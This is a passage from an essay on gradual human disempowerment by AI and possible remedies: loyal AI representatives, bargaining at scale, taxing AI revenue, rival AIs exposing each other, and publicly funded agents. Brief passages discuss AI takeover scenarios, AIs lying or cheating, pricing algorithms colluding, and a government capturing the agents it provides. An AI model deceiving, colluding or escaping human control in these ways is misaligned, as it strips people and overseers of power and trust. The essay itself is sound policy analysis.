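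The objection is right about wages, but the timing problem is less clear-cut, because workers won't all lose their jobs at once and a representative can be useful long before it is brilliant. Sharp and colleagues point out that agents could find benefits people are entitled to and fill in the forms, which would help poorer people most. Those benefits still depend on a government willing to pay them. People without work or savings would have to rely on their rights and votes, or on joining with others.

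### Acting together

Representatives could help people act together. In the lawsuit example, if the representatives of all 10,000 customers found each other and pooled their $100 budgets, they would have $1 million, as much as the company.

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, explores this kind of cooperation in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts by private agreement if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose noise from a factory costs each of 10,000 neighbours $50 a year, and the factory could stop it for $200,000 a year. If the neighbours paid $20 each, they would each be $30 better off, but hardly anyone would organise 10,000 people for that. Representatives could arrange the deal almost for free, each agreeing to pay only if enough others did.

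Some public money is already going into loyal AI representatives. A programme thesis by Obadia (2026) for ARIA, a British research funding agency, describes agents that would faithfully represent people, cheaply negotiating deals and checking that the other side keeps them.

This is a good answer to Kulveit's point about coordination when people want the same thing, but a weaker one when they don't, for example if half the neighbours work at the factory. The agreement also starts from whatever rights people already have, which is why the neighbours in the example have to pay for quiet. A reader commenting on the essay on the Cosmos Institute's website objected that a world run by such contracts might still favour the rich, because they would have better agents.

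Companies can coordinate too. Sharp and colleagues cite research showing that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Easier bargaining would help customers unite against a seller, but it could also help sellers collude.

### Acting while people still have votes and wealth

Greenblatt wants people to have representatives early so that they can use the power they still have. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, similarly argues that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI, and that the main protections against disempowerment will be political. The token-tax proposal calls for taxing AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens.

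The tax wouldn't have to be enormous. In the first year of the wealth example, individuals gain 2.4 and institutions gain 3.2, for a total of 5.6. If the state took 30 per cent of the institutions' gain and gave it to individuals, they would gain 2.4 + 0.96 = 3.36, which is 60 per cent of the total. Repeating this every year would keep their share of total wealth at 60 per cent. The tax would have to be added to any taxes that the growth rates already reflect.

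Keeping such a tax in place could be harder than calculating it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz supports taxing AI revenue but doubts the policy would hold up politically. He also thinks limiting how people use AI would take even more coordination than pausing its development, because every company and country that held back would lose out to those that didn't.

Davidson is more optimistic and thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. A sudden AI takeover could be over before anyone understood it, but gradual disempowerment would let people watch the problem develop and use powerful AI to respond. If everyone were losing power, they would all have a strong reason to stop it.

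A "gradual" process may still be fast, though. Mowshowitz reports one estimate that it could take 5 to 10 years, enough time for only one or two general elections in many countries. Even when people recognise a slow danger, they can fail to agree on what to do, as they have with climate change. The people who lost their influence first would have the strongest reason to act, but they would also be the least able to.

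Davidson's argument is most convincing about the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies. He can't see why, with truthful AI advising them, they would compete so hard that they all lost control. He thinks extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power despite aligned AI. He may be right, but ordinary people want representatives precisely to prevent others from concentrating power.

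### Rival AIs as a check

In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin argues that people should get AIs to compete and to report each other, because soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs lying or cheating. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he compares this to how people already set lawyers against each other.

The AIs would need separate identities, so that each had something to gain or lose. Brin suggests rewarding those that expose a rival's faults with more memory or processing power. In *can dumb apes plan for future ai* (2023), he adds that AIs can't be rivals if the same corporation or politburo controls them.

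Brin's plan could work well where institutions have opposing interests. A bank's AI would have good reason to expose fraud by a competing bank, but much less reason to expose something that benefits all banks, such as a tax loophole. In Kulveit's scenario, the institutions' AIs are loyal to their owners, and a perfectly loyal AI wouldn't report its own company. Individuals' representatives could do the reporting, but they would need to see what companies and governments were doing, and institutions can keep their records private.

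### Who should protect the public?

The state could address inequality between people's AI representatives by giving everyone an equally good one. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that every citizen is entitled to use a good enough agent. The government could run a public agent or help people pay for private ones.

This would make citizens more equal to each other, but not to a company with a stronger AI. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions that the credentials Kapoor and colleagues propose could also let agents deal only with others of similar ability. That would suit a market like Anthropic's, where people could trade with someone else. It would help a patient much less if they needed an operation and every hospital had a stronger agent.

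The state could go further and limit how powerful an AI any company may use. Sharp and colleagues warn that such limits could hold back useful innovation. The state would also have to limit its own AI, and citizens would need some way to check that it had.

The most serious danger is that the state could take control of the representatives it provides. The commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that a government could require every representative to put the law ahead of the person it represents, which sounds reasonable, and then rewrite the law to give itself complete control. It could do this while leaving every citizen with exactly the same AI.

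States sometimes pay people to oppose them. Public defenders in the United States argue against the government that funds them. They can do this partly because judges and professional rules protect their independence. Their main problem is usually money, and many have far more clients than they can properly represent. A public AI could also be underfunded, leaving people with a loyal but cheap model against a much better one.

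Letting people spend public money on a private agent of their choice would make it harder for the state to capture these agents, because the government would have to corrupt several suppliers instead of one. But the suppliers might serve themselves, and large ones could gain influence over their regulators. A single public supplier is also risky, because people might be unable to leave if the service became bad.

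Institutions can also protect people who would lose any negotiation. A tax that funds an income for everyone helps a person with no job and an ineffective representative. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, measuring how much influence people still have, making democratic processes faster and more representative, and requiring human oversight of important decisions. Mowshowitz doubts that oversight would achieve much if the overseers couldn't understand the decisions and risked losing their jobs whenever they slowed the AI down.

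The gradual disempowerment argument applies to these institutions too. If governments serve people partly because they need them, it isn't obvious why Kulveit's citizen-serving state would go on serving people it no longer needed. Norway's example is encouraging, but its government still depends on Norwegian workers and soldiers.

The two remedies could support each other. Representatives could warn citizens when a government was weakening their rights, and the courts could punish a government that interfered with the representatives. A constitution could guarantee both the funding and a choice of suppliers. The constitution would work for as long as a government had something to lose by breaking it, and a government that no longer needed its people to work or fight would have less to lose.
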